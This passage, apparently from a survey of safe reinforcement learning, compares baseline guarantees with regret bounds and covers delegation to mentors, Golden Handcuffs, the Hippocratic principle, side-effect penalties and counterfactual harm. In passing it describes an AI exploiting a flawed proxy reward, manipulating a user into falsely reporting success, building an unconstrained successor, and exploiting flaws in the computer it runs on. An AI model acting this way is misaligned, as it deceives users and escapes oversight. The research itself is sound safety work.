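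Their theory also covers a second set of candidates, which limits the average error weighted by how often each answer appears in the reward model's training data. The proxy may then be very wrong about rare answers. If the baseline supplies the data, the actual average error in the example is 0.069. D makes up only 1% of the data, so its reward could be anywhere between −5.9 and 7.9. Applying each criterion to this set gives:

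| Criterion | Policy | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | A 66%, B 33%, D 1.1% | 0.57 |
| Worst-case regret | B 48%, D 52% | −0.66 |
| Worst-case improvement | A 38%, B 60%, D 2% | 0.63 |

Maximising worst-case return and maximising worst-case improvement both give quantilizers here, with q = 0.91 and q = 0.5 respectively. The policy that maximises worst-case improvement is guaranteed to gain at least 0.014 over the baseline, and it actually gains 0.092. Minimising worst-case regret gives a policy that chooses D about half the time because, given the data, missing out on D could be as bad as choosing it. Wang and colleagues restrict their analysis of this set to policies close to the initial one, which would prevent such a large move towards D.

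### Random errors and shared errors

Designers can also ask how likely a new policy is to do worse than the baseline. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that the models scored the same answer very differently. They propose restricting changes to the policy more tightly where the reward estimates have high variance.

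Banerjee and colleagues give a toy example with three actions, in which the reward estimate for the worst action is especially noisy. The reference policy picks each action equally often. The ordinary method, which ignores variance, produced a policy with a 39% chance of earning less than the reference policy. Taking variance into account reduced that chance to 0.15%. They also prove that their method is never more likely than the ordinary one to fall below the reference policy, provided that its limit on change is scaled to be at least as strict everywhere as the ordinary method's. They acknowledge that the ordinary method may earn more when the estimates are good.

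The theorem assumes that the errors are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Reward models trained on clicks would instead share an error. Ten of them would all score D at about 1, so the variance would be low and the method would allow a large move towards D. Some of the experiments with language models have the same limitation. In these, another language model gave each text a range of scores, and Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the middle of that range, so the errors averaged out by construction.

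### Getting both guarantees by asking people

Reward models trained on the same flawed signal share its errors, so correcting them requires outside information, such as human judgements. The reward repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asks people to compare a policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. It has separate theorems for regret against the best policy and for doing no worse than a baseline.

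For the version with extra comparisons between other policies, the regret theorem bounds the true regret over T rounds of questions at the order of d√T, where d is the number of features that determine the return. The designer chooses the factor by which a comparison with the reference policy may be less informative than the best available comparison, and the bound is proportional to this factor.

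The baseline theorem needs only comparisons with the reference policy. If the learner retrains on the repaired reward and its policy does not change, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. This is because the policy is optimal for a reward that agrees with all of people's answers, so people cannot have preferred the reference policy's behaviour. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, compare all pairs of possible trajectories from the two policies, and judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible. It does not establish how many rounds the learner needs before its policy stops changing.

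Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the version without the extra comparisons, so the regret theorem does not cover their experiments. The simulated answers were noisy and based on returns, so they do not fully meet the assumptions of the baseline theorem either. The repaired rewards still produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four test environments, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, however, the policy eventually got worse when they optimised the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had.

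## What can be guaranteed when some mistakes are permanent?

When a single mistake can destroy all future reward, a learner cannot safely experiment to find out which actions to avoid.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner is in a hallway with two identical doors and earns 0.6 for each round it stays there. Behind one door it would earn 1 every round, and behind the other it would earn 0. The learner does not know which door is which and cannot come back after going through either.

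Averaged over the two possible arrangements, a round behind a door earns 0.5 and a round in the hallway earns 0.6. No strategy can therefore average more than 0.6 per round, while the best policy for each arrangement earns 1. So the learner's regret over n rounds is at least 0.4n in at least one arrangement. Waiting does not help, because the learner can only find out which arrangement it is in by going through a door. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

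A baseline guarantee is easy to give here. If the baseline is to stay in the hallway, a learner that stays there does exactly as well. Its regret against the best policy is large, but all of that regret comes from gains it missed.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time. The UCRL2 bound assumes a finite diameter, which rules out traps. Algorithms that rely on random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

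### Letting an adviser take the risky step

A person may know which action is safe without being able to write that knowledge as a program. Delegative reinforcement learning makes use of such knowledge by letting the learner leave any decision to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the learner had taken it, and the learner sees both the action and the result.

The adviser need not be an expert. Kosoy requires two things of the adviser in every state:

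- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the best average reward still achievable in the long run. Mistakes that only cost time are acceptable.
- The adviser takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability of more than ε.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. At regular intervals it draws one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the policy that is optimal for it. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take that action, and if so, it delegates to the adviser. It updates the probabilities after every round and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

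While the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner on its own takes only actions that the adviser might take, and none of these leads into a trap. It also does not need to delegate often. When it delegates, the hypothesis it is following gives the action a probability above ε, and some other hypothesis gives it zero. If the adviser takes the action, that refutes the second hypothesis, and if the adviser repeatedly does something else, the first becomes less likely. In the hallway, the learner needs to delegate only once if the adviser always uses the good door.

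For a discount factor γ, the learner looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Kosoy proves that its regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and its number of delegations of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, these terms alone would give a regret of about 1,000 and about ten delegations, but the other factors in the bounds are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and four actions, ε is 0.1, and the parameter that measures the loss from recoverable mistakes is 10. If the theorem's unspecified constant is set to 1, it guarantees an average regret per round below 0.1 only when the horizon is at least about 3.5 trillion rounds.

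Regret in this theorem is the shortfall from the best policy, so the learner can do far better than its adviser. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, even an adviser who chooses at random meets both conditions. A learner that always delegated to such an adviser would have regret that grows in proportion to the horizon.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the reward function. Suppose the adviser is the four-action baseline and the reward is the proxy. The baseline chooses D, the best action by the proxy, 1% of the time, so it meets both conditions for any ε below 0.01. With a long enough horizon, the learner will choose D almost always, and its true return will be near −2. If the baseline never chose D, it would fail the second condition, and the theorem would not apply.

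### A catastrophe the adviser cannot avert

The first condition is hard to meet when a disaster is already approaching. If every round carries some chance of catastrophe until somebody averts it, each delay reduces long-run value. Only an adviser who averts the catastrophe in the best way would then meet the condition, and that adviser would need little help.

Kosoy has also analysed a weaker condition that divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt ones. The adviser must avoid all long-run losses in safe states, but in dangerous states the adviser may let a catastrophe happen with a small probability δ per round. If the best policy needs τ rounds on average to reach safety, the learner's regret, as a share of the largest possible return, is of order

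δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4),

provided that the horizon is much longer than both τ and the average time until a catastrophe.

Kosoy's example works like a combination lock. In each round, a catastrophe strikes with a probability of about 1/n⁵ unless the right code of n binary digits has been entered. The adviser enters and deletes digits at random but recognises the right code when it is complete. With 30 digits, the adviser would need on the order of a billion rounds to find the code, while the catastrophe would strike after about 24 million on average. The best policy enters the code in about 30 rounds, with a risk of catastrophe of roughly 1 in 800,000.

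The learner has a fixed list of candidate codes. It can enter a candidate and let the adviser decide whether to confirm it, so it combines its own ability to search with the adviser's ability to judge. For codes of n digits and a horizon of n⁶ rounds, the learner's risk of catastrophe is of order n^(−1/4). This approaches zero as n grows, while the adviser's own risk approaches 1. But the bound falls slowly. Leaving out constants, it is 0.43 for 30 digits and reaches 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

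### Measuring regret against a mentor

A finite list of hypotheses is unrealistic for a system that never sees the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that what a mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If two situations are a distance r apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds at most L · r to the risk of catastrophe, for some constant L.

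In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. It never observes how dangerous its actions were. Regret is the difference between two probabilities of surviving all rounds:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

The chance of avoiding a permanent mistake is multiplied across rounds, so a low average risk per round is not enough to make an agent safe over many rounds. An agent with a risk of one in a thousand per round has about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10,000 rounds without such a mistake.

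Similarity alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, its maximum. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent cannot use the answer in one section to work out the answer in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 per round, but the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor never fails.

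The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The agent uses a standard learning algorithm, Hedge, to predict what the mentor would do, and asks occasional random questions for feedback. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor gave the answer the agent is about to use. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each. Total regret and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero as the number of rounds grows, but more slowly when situations take more features to describe. The table gives the theorem's rates after a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms.

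| Features | Regret | Rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, reducing the regret to 0.01 would take about 10⁴² rounds.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, with both starting in the same state and each following its own path, so a trap that only the agent enters counts in full. The proof shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe under every permitted risk must follow the mentor closely enough to earn nearly as much reward.

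If the baseline is the mentor's policy, a bound on regret against the mentor is also a baseline guarantee, and it is proved with the tools of regret analysis. The two-door argument does not rule out such a bound, because the agent can ask the mentor which door to use. However, the bound does not guarantee any improvement on the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build it.

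This kind of guarantee also holds when the proxy reward is wrong, because the agent learns from the mentor's actions and never uses a reward signal. The bound for avoiding catastrophe holds simultaneously for every risk function that satisfies the similarity assumption, so nobody has to specify the true risk function if it is among them.

### Golden Handcuffs

A mentor can also guard an agent that does optimise a reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall to −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

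The agent normally maximises its expected reward. One of several trusted mentors takes over in two cases:

- The agent's expected average reward, with later rewards discounted, falls to −1 or below. With L = 1,000, this happens if the agent sees a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever.
- A random draw starts a period of exploration. The chance of this at step t is t^(−1/3), and the mentor then stays in charge for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

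The safety proof uses Cohen and colleagues' argument against imitations to the agent's advantage. Some of the environments the agent considers behave like the real one until an event E first happens, and give a reward of −L from then on. If a short program can recognise E, such an environment keeps a noticeable weight, so the optimising part of the agent avoids any action that would complete E.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part never triggers E before a mentor has done so, provided that L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. The definition of E does not depend on the reward, so this holds even if the reward is wrong. The guarantee gives less protection against harmful actions that mentors sometimes take. If L is 1,000 times the threshold and E is the choice of D, the optimising part may choose D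 once mentors have chosen it 36 times. Mentors who choose D 1% of the time would reach that number in about 3,600 steps.

The companion performance theorem counts the steps from which the best mentor would do noticeably better than the agent. Over the first T steps, this count grows more slowly than roughly T^(2/3). Like γ-regret, it ignores the damage from traps the agent has already entered, so the safety theorem has to rule out those traps.

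Raising L to satisfy one theorem weakens the bound in the other. An event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an L of about 10³⁰, even with C set to zero. The performance bound contains a term proportional to L² · T^(2/3), so with this L it is vacuous until T exceeds 10¹⁸⁰. The exploration schedule also keeps the mentors involved for a long time. With γ = 0.99, they are in charge for about 70% of steps around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

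Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They name other limits too. The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may never achieve something that its mentors cannot. The mentors must remain safe even in situations that the agent's optimising part has created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who takes over later may be unable to stop that successor.

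### The Hippocratic principle

A mentor can also be the person whom the system is supposed to help. Kosoy has proposed that an AI should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, as judged by the user's own beliefs. This is the Hippocratic principle. Formally, for every T,

E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E_{π_u, μ}[V(T)] − E_{π_a, μ}[V(T)] )₊ ] ≤ ε.

Here υ is a possible universe, drawn from the AI's prior ζ. Each universe has its own environment μ, user policy π_u and function V, which gives the value the user would place on a state. The AI's policy is π_a. T is an event at which one stops and judges the outcome, and it must eventually happen under any policy. The subscript ₊ means that negative numbers count as zero, and ε is a small tolerance.

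The user's policy is the baseline, and the bracket contains the AI's loss relative to it in one universe. Because of the ₊, gains in one universe cannot make up for losses in another. Suppose the AI gains 0.5 in one universe and loses 0.1 in another that is equally likely. Its average improvement is 0.2, but the formula gives 0.05, so the AI fails the test for any ε below 0.05.

The condition must hold for every T because the user may want to switch the AI off at any time. An AI that did damage now and planned to repair it later would violate the condition for a T between the damage and the repair.

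The principle also applies to a designer's choice between running such an AI and continuing to look for a better design. Continuing to look is part of what the user would do alone, so if the AI satisfies the principle, running it is at least as good by the designer's own standards, up to the tolerance.

### Repeated short steps

An AI that hands every decision to the user satisfies the principle but is useless. Kosoy's proposed protocol shows how an AI might satisfy it and still be useful. The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, and repeatedly reports a timeline, meaning the probabilities of success and of failure by each future date if the user carries on alone. The AI learns what the user tends to do and report. Actions that would corrupt the report, such as manipulating the user into false confidence, count as failures of the task.

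The protocol repeats a short cycle:

1. The AI reads off the chance that the user would fail within the next short period, say an hour.
2. It considers what the user might do in that hour and ranks these plans by how good a timeline the user would report at the end.
3. It picks at random from the top fraction φ of the plans, as a quantilizer does. If the user's own risk of corruption is ε, the AI's is at most ε/φ.
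4. It carries out the plan only if the gain outweighs this risk, and otherwise lets the user act.

Suppose the user alone has a 30% chance of eventual success and a 0.1% chance of failing in the next hour. With φ = 0.1, the AI's risk for the hour is at most 1%. Taking over is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success above 30.3% when nothing goes wrong. Over 20 hours, the AI's total risk could reach 18%, compared with 2% for the user alone, so the AI has to keep finding real improvements.

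An early explanation of the protocol used the user's chance of eventual success, which a later one corrected to the short-term risk. The early version works if the user has a 99% chance of success, because at most 1% of the user's plans can then be bad. But people mostly want help with hard tasks. If the user has only a 10% chance of success, 90% of the plans fail, and the top tenth could consist entirely of plans that end in a false report of success. The quantilizer bound is useful only if the initial probability of failure is small, and the chance of failing within the next hour can be small even when eventual failure is likely.

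### How much the user has to get right

The protocol relies heavily on the user's judgement. In chess, many of the strongest moves look bad to people, so an AI that seeks positions its user likes will miss them. Kosoy answers that the user can judge a move by where it came from. Somebody who knows that an exhaustive search produced a move can trust it without understanding it. This helps when the user has good reason to trust the method, which is harder to arrange outside games.

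An AI pursuing a distant outcome could also reach it through a series of harmless-looking steps. The protocol avoids this danger by giving the AI no distant goal. In each cycle, the AI aims for the best report at the end of that cycle, then starts again. This makes the protocol depend even more on the reports.

Kosoy acknowledges that the protocol would play chess better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program, and might therefore lose to an AI without such limits. The protocol also confines the AI to things the user might do. Kosoy accepts these limits in exchange for safety, and offers the protocol only as evidence that the principle is achievable. Other methods may satisfy the principle with less loss of capability, for example by assuming that the user is partly rational.

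The guarantee can fail altogether if the AI cannot model the user accurately. An AI might be capable enough to do great damage but not to understand that the user would object. For this case, Kosoy has suggested a second condition, a limit on dangerousness. Dangerousness is how much worse the outcome is when the AI, rather than the baseline policy, runs until some event S, such as the arrival of a better AI. In both cases, the policy that is best by the user's beliefs takes over after S. Without S, the measure could miss an AI that leaves the present untouched but destroys opportunities its successor would have used.

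To meet this limit, the AI would act only on predictions about the user's answers that it has checked against real answers, and follow the baseline when it has no such predictions. These checks cover only the questions asked so far, so they cannot rule out that a further argument would change the user's mind. The limit may therefore be impossible to meet if the AI has to learn from debates.

A more basic objection is that the learner inside the protocol may have aims of its own. The proofs describe a system that adjusts the probabilities of given hypotheses, and such a system has no aims. But to predict the results of research better than the user can, an AI may have to invent new concepts, which could require a goal-directed search. The goals of that search might differ from accurate prediction, and a proof of low regret would have to rule this out. The bounds also ignore ways the system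 might affect the world other than through its official output, such as exploiting a flaw in the computer it runs on. On the first point, Kosoy holds that any learning method worth using, including deep learning, must have vanishing regret relative to some natural prior. But researchers do not yet know how to describe that prior for deep learning, so they cannot use it to check whether a real system meets this condition.

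## Is "no worse than the baseline" enough?

A baseline guarantee can hold for the true reward and still allow bad results. Its value depends on the baseline, and it usually covers only the average result of replacing the baseline policy once.

### Four possible baselines

The baseline is often the policy that produced the data, but it doesn't have to be. Cho and colleagues compare new policies with the status quo, even when the data come from a separate experiment. Other authors compare a system with the present state of the world, with a system that does nothing, or with people carrying on without the system.

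The choice of baseline can change whether a policy counts as "no worse than the baseline". In the four-action example, always choosing A has a true return of 0.5. The table compares this with the true returns of four baselines.

| Baseline | Its true return | Improvement from always choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment that chose all four actions equally often | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Showing no advert at all | 0 | 0.5 |
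| The policy in use | 0.538 | −0.038 |
| Editors who choose A and B equally often | 0.65 | −0.15 |

Whether a new policy is no worse than the baseline can also depend on whether the world would have changed without it. Suppose the new policy chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the true reward of B changes soon after the switch from the baseline.

| New reward of B | Return of the new policy | Change from the old level of 0.538 | Improvement over the old policy at the new rewards |
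|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.47 | −0.068 | 0.112 |
| 1.4 | 0.59 | 0.052 | −0.128 |

In the first case, people are worse off than before but better off than under the old policy. In the second, they are better off than before but have missed most of an improvement that would have come anyway.

In the grid example of Marklund and colleagues, the baseline value of 7.8 includes 3.7 from improvements that people would go on making without the system. Freezing the present state would give only 4.1. A system that achieved 6 would do better than freezing the present state but would leave people worse off than if nobody had deployed it.

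### Side effects and doing nothing

Research on side effects shows how much can go wrong with simple baselines. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained agents in small grid worlds with a penalty for moving the world away from a baseline state. They compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** In a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating it is an irreversible change, so under most versions of the penalty the agent took the dish off the belt, although this did not help with its task.
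- **Never having acted.** The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.
- **Skipping only the latest action.** This baseline removed the incentive to put the vase back.

The last baseline has problems too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that may knock over a vase. The agent should close the door behind it, but it has already received the whole penalty for opening the door and gains nothing by closing it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road will crash if its driver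 does nothing, so an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needed a new baseline.

These penalties apply to any change, good or bad, while a baseline guarantee compares how good the outcomes are. The guarantee would not reward the agent for putting the vase back, but would allow it, because a broken vase is no worse than what would have happened without the agent. The guarantee is also worthless when the baseline is very bad, such as a car with nobody at the wheel.

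Comparing the system with people acting without it avoids this problem, but requires predicting what they would do. What they would do without the system may also change once they start using it. If doctors lose a skill because software has taken over the task, the baseline will become easier to beat each year.

### How small losses add up

Safe policy improvement allows each new policy a small loss and a small chance of exceeding it. Suppose a system is updated fifty times, and each update may lose up to 0.02 relative to the previous version, with a 5% chance of losing more. Even if every update stays within its limit, the losses can add up to 1.0. In the four-action example, this would happen if each update moved about 0.8 percentage points of the choices to D. The system would end up choosing D 40% of the time, and its true return would fall from 0.538 to −0.462. If failures are independent,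 the probability that at least one update exceeds its limit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

One remedy is to divide a fixed allowance among the updates. For a single comparison, a typical bound needs only about 2.3 times as many records to cut the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% per update, because the data required grow with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting the permitted loss from 0.02 to 0.0004 takes 2,500 times as many, because estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of records.

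Another remedy is to compare every update with the original baseline. The total permitted loss then stays at 0.02 no matter how many updates there are, but this test doesn't protect later gains. If the four-action system had improved to 0.8, an update that took it back to 0.518 would still pass.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) found both problems in simulations. The US Food and Drug Administration was considering letting manufacturers update approved software under rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues judged each model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new model was allowed to be up to 0.05 worse on one measure if it was better on the other.

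In one simulation, each proposed model lost 0.025 on one measure and gained 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated from one model to the next. Every model was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 0.0125. Because new models were compared only with the latest approved one, both measures fell well below their original levels. Researchers who study drug trials call this kind of decline "bio-creep".

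In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing them only with the original model gave the worst results, much like approving everything. Requiring each new model to pass a test against every previously approved model worked well in both simulations. If every test result is correct, this rule ensures that the system is never worse than its best approved version by more than the permitted loss. In the second simulation, however, comparing new models with only the latest version gave the best average performance, because those tests were less strict. The error guarantees assume that the patient population stays roughly the same.

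### Harm to individuals

Because a return is an average, gains for some people can offset losses for others. In the four-action example, a policy that chooses B 90.7% of the time and D 9.3% has a true return of 0.54, just above the baseline's 0.538. But it gives D to nine times as many people as the baseline does.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure such losses person by person. Suppose half the patients with a disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but 10% of all patients given treatment 2 die when they would have survived without it.

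Their definition compares what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action:

expected harm = E[ max(0, utility under the default action − utility under the action taken) ].

The expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm equals the improvement over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). A baseline guarantee limits only this difference. To avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple of the harm from the utility. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

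The default action is itself a baseline, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated when the guidelines require treatment, the natural default is the required treatment, so the doctor causes harm. A bystander with no duty of care who does the same causes no harm, because the default for them is not to treat.

We also cannot observe what would have happened to the same person under another action. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) calls this the main limitation of such measures. In the example, a trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with either treatment. These figures fit any rate of harm from 0 to 20%, so the two treatments would look the same in the trial.

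In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) consider it unrealistic to demand that a policy for a whole population harm nobody. They instead limit the largest harm consistent with the data. Suppose a new treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more on average, but the treatment could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with 5% in the second group. The gain divided by the worst-case harm is 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so their method gives the new treatment to the second group first.

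Giving harm more weight than benefit can lead to strange choices. In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) consider someone who must play the game with either a 1/6 or a 1/7 risk of death. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the lower risk saves someone who would have died in 14.3% of cases and kills someone who would have lived in 11.9%. A person who weighs harm 1.5 times as heavily as benefit would therefore keep the higher risk. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest evaluating each person's probability of survival instead of treating the outcome of each spin as already fixed. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that the same preference can be reasonable in other settings, even with the same numbers. For example, if 6/7 of arrested people would avoid rearrest under cash bail and 5/6 would if released without it, preferring release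 is not absurd.

Counting the people harmed also creates a problem for repeated updates. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an invented example with three treatments for latent tuberculosis.

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
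| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis |

Latent tuberculosis ranks as better than both resistant forms, and the multidrug-resistant form as better than the extensively resistant one. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics then makes at least half the patients better off, and so does switching from strong to weak antibiotics. But switching from no treatment to weak antibiotics makes at least two-thirds of patients worse off. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which cannot produce such a cycle. The ranking of treatments then depends on the utilities chosen, and the average can again hide who is made worse off.

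### Rare disasters

Suppose a new policy earns 0.05 more reward than the baseline in every round but has a 1 in 100,000 chance per round of a disaster that reduces its reward by 4,000. It improves on the baseline by 0.01 per round on average, yet the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 rounds is 63%.

A designer can set a separate limit on disasters. Cho and colleagues allow several "guardrail" outcomes, each with its own permitted loss against the baseline, and guarantee with high probability that all the limits hold at once. But a limit is hard to check when the event is rare. If a new policy causes no disasters in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its disaster rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a disaster.

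### The case for regret

Matching the baseline is a poor goal if the baseline is dangerous. If an existing system has a 1% risk of disaster each year, a replacement with the same risk satisfies the guarantee, but the chance of a disaster within 50 years is about 39%. If a safer policy exists, the replacement's regret includes the extra risk compared with that policy, while its improvement over the baseline is zero.

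Keeping a mediocre baseline also means giving up the gains from a better policy. In the four-action example, the operator loses 0.262 per round by not switching to B, or 2,620 over 10,000 rounds. Feng and colleagues point out that medical software can't learn from new patients if it must stay unchanged after approval. Because a regulator could avoid approving bad updates by rejecting every update, Feng and colleagues also measure average performance over time, which they compare to regret.

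A cautious operator may also lose users to a less cautious competitor. Suppose a competitor always chooses D, which gets more clicks, and half the users move to it. The cautious operator still meets its guarantee, but the average true return across all users falls from 0.538 to −0.731. If a better service would keep those users, this is a reason to aim for low true regret. But if a company's survival depends on clicks, the operator would have to choose D too in order to compete.

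### Recovering a missed gain later

The usual reply is that a missed gain can often be recovered. If the operator keeps the baseline for another 1,000 rounds and then switches to B, the delay causes a one-time loss of 262. With a discount factor of 0.999, waiting 100 rounds gives up about 10% of the total value of a permanent improvement. Entering a trap gives up all of it and may lose much more.

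The reply is weaker when the opportunity will not last. A better treatment next year does not help a patient who dies this year, and a company that has lost its users may not get them back. A missed gain can also be recovered later only if somebody keeps looking for it. An operator who only runs the baseline will never find out about action E.
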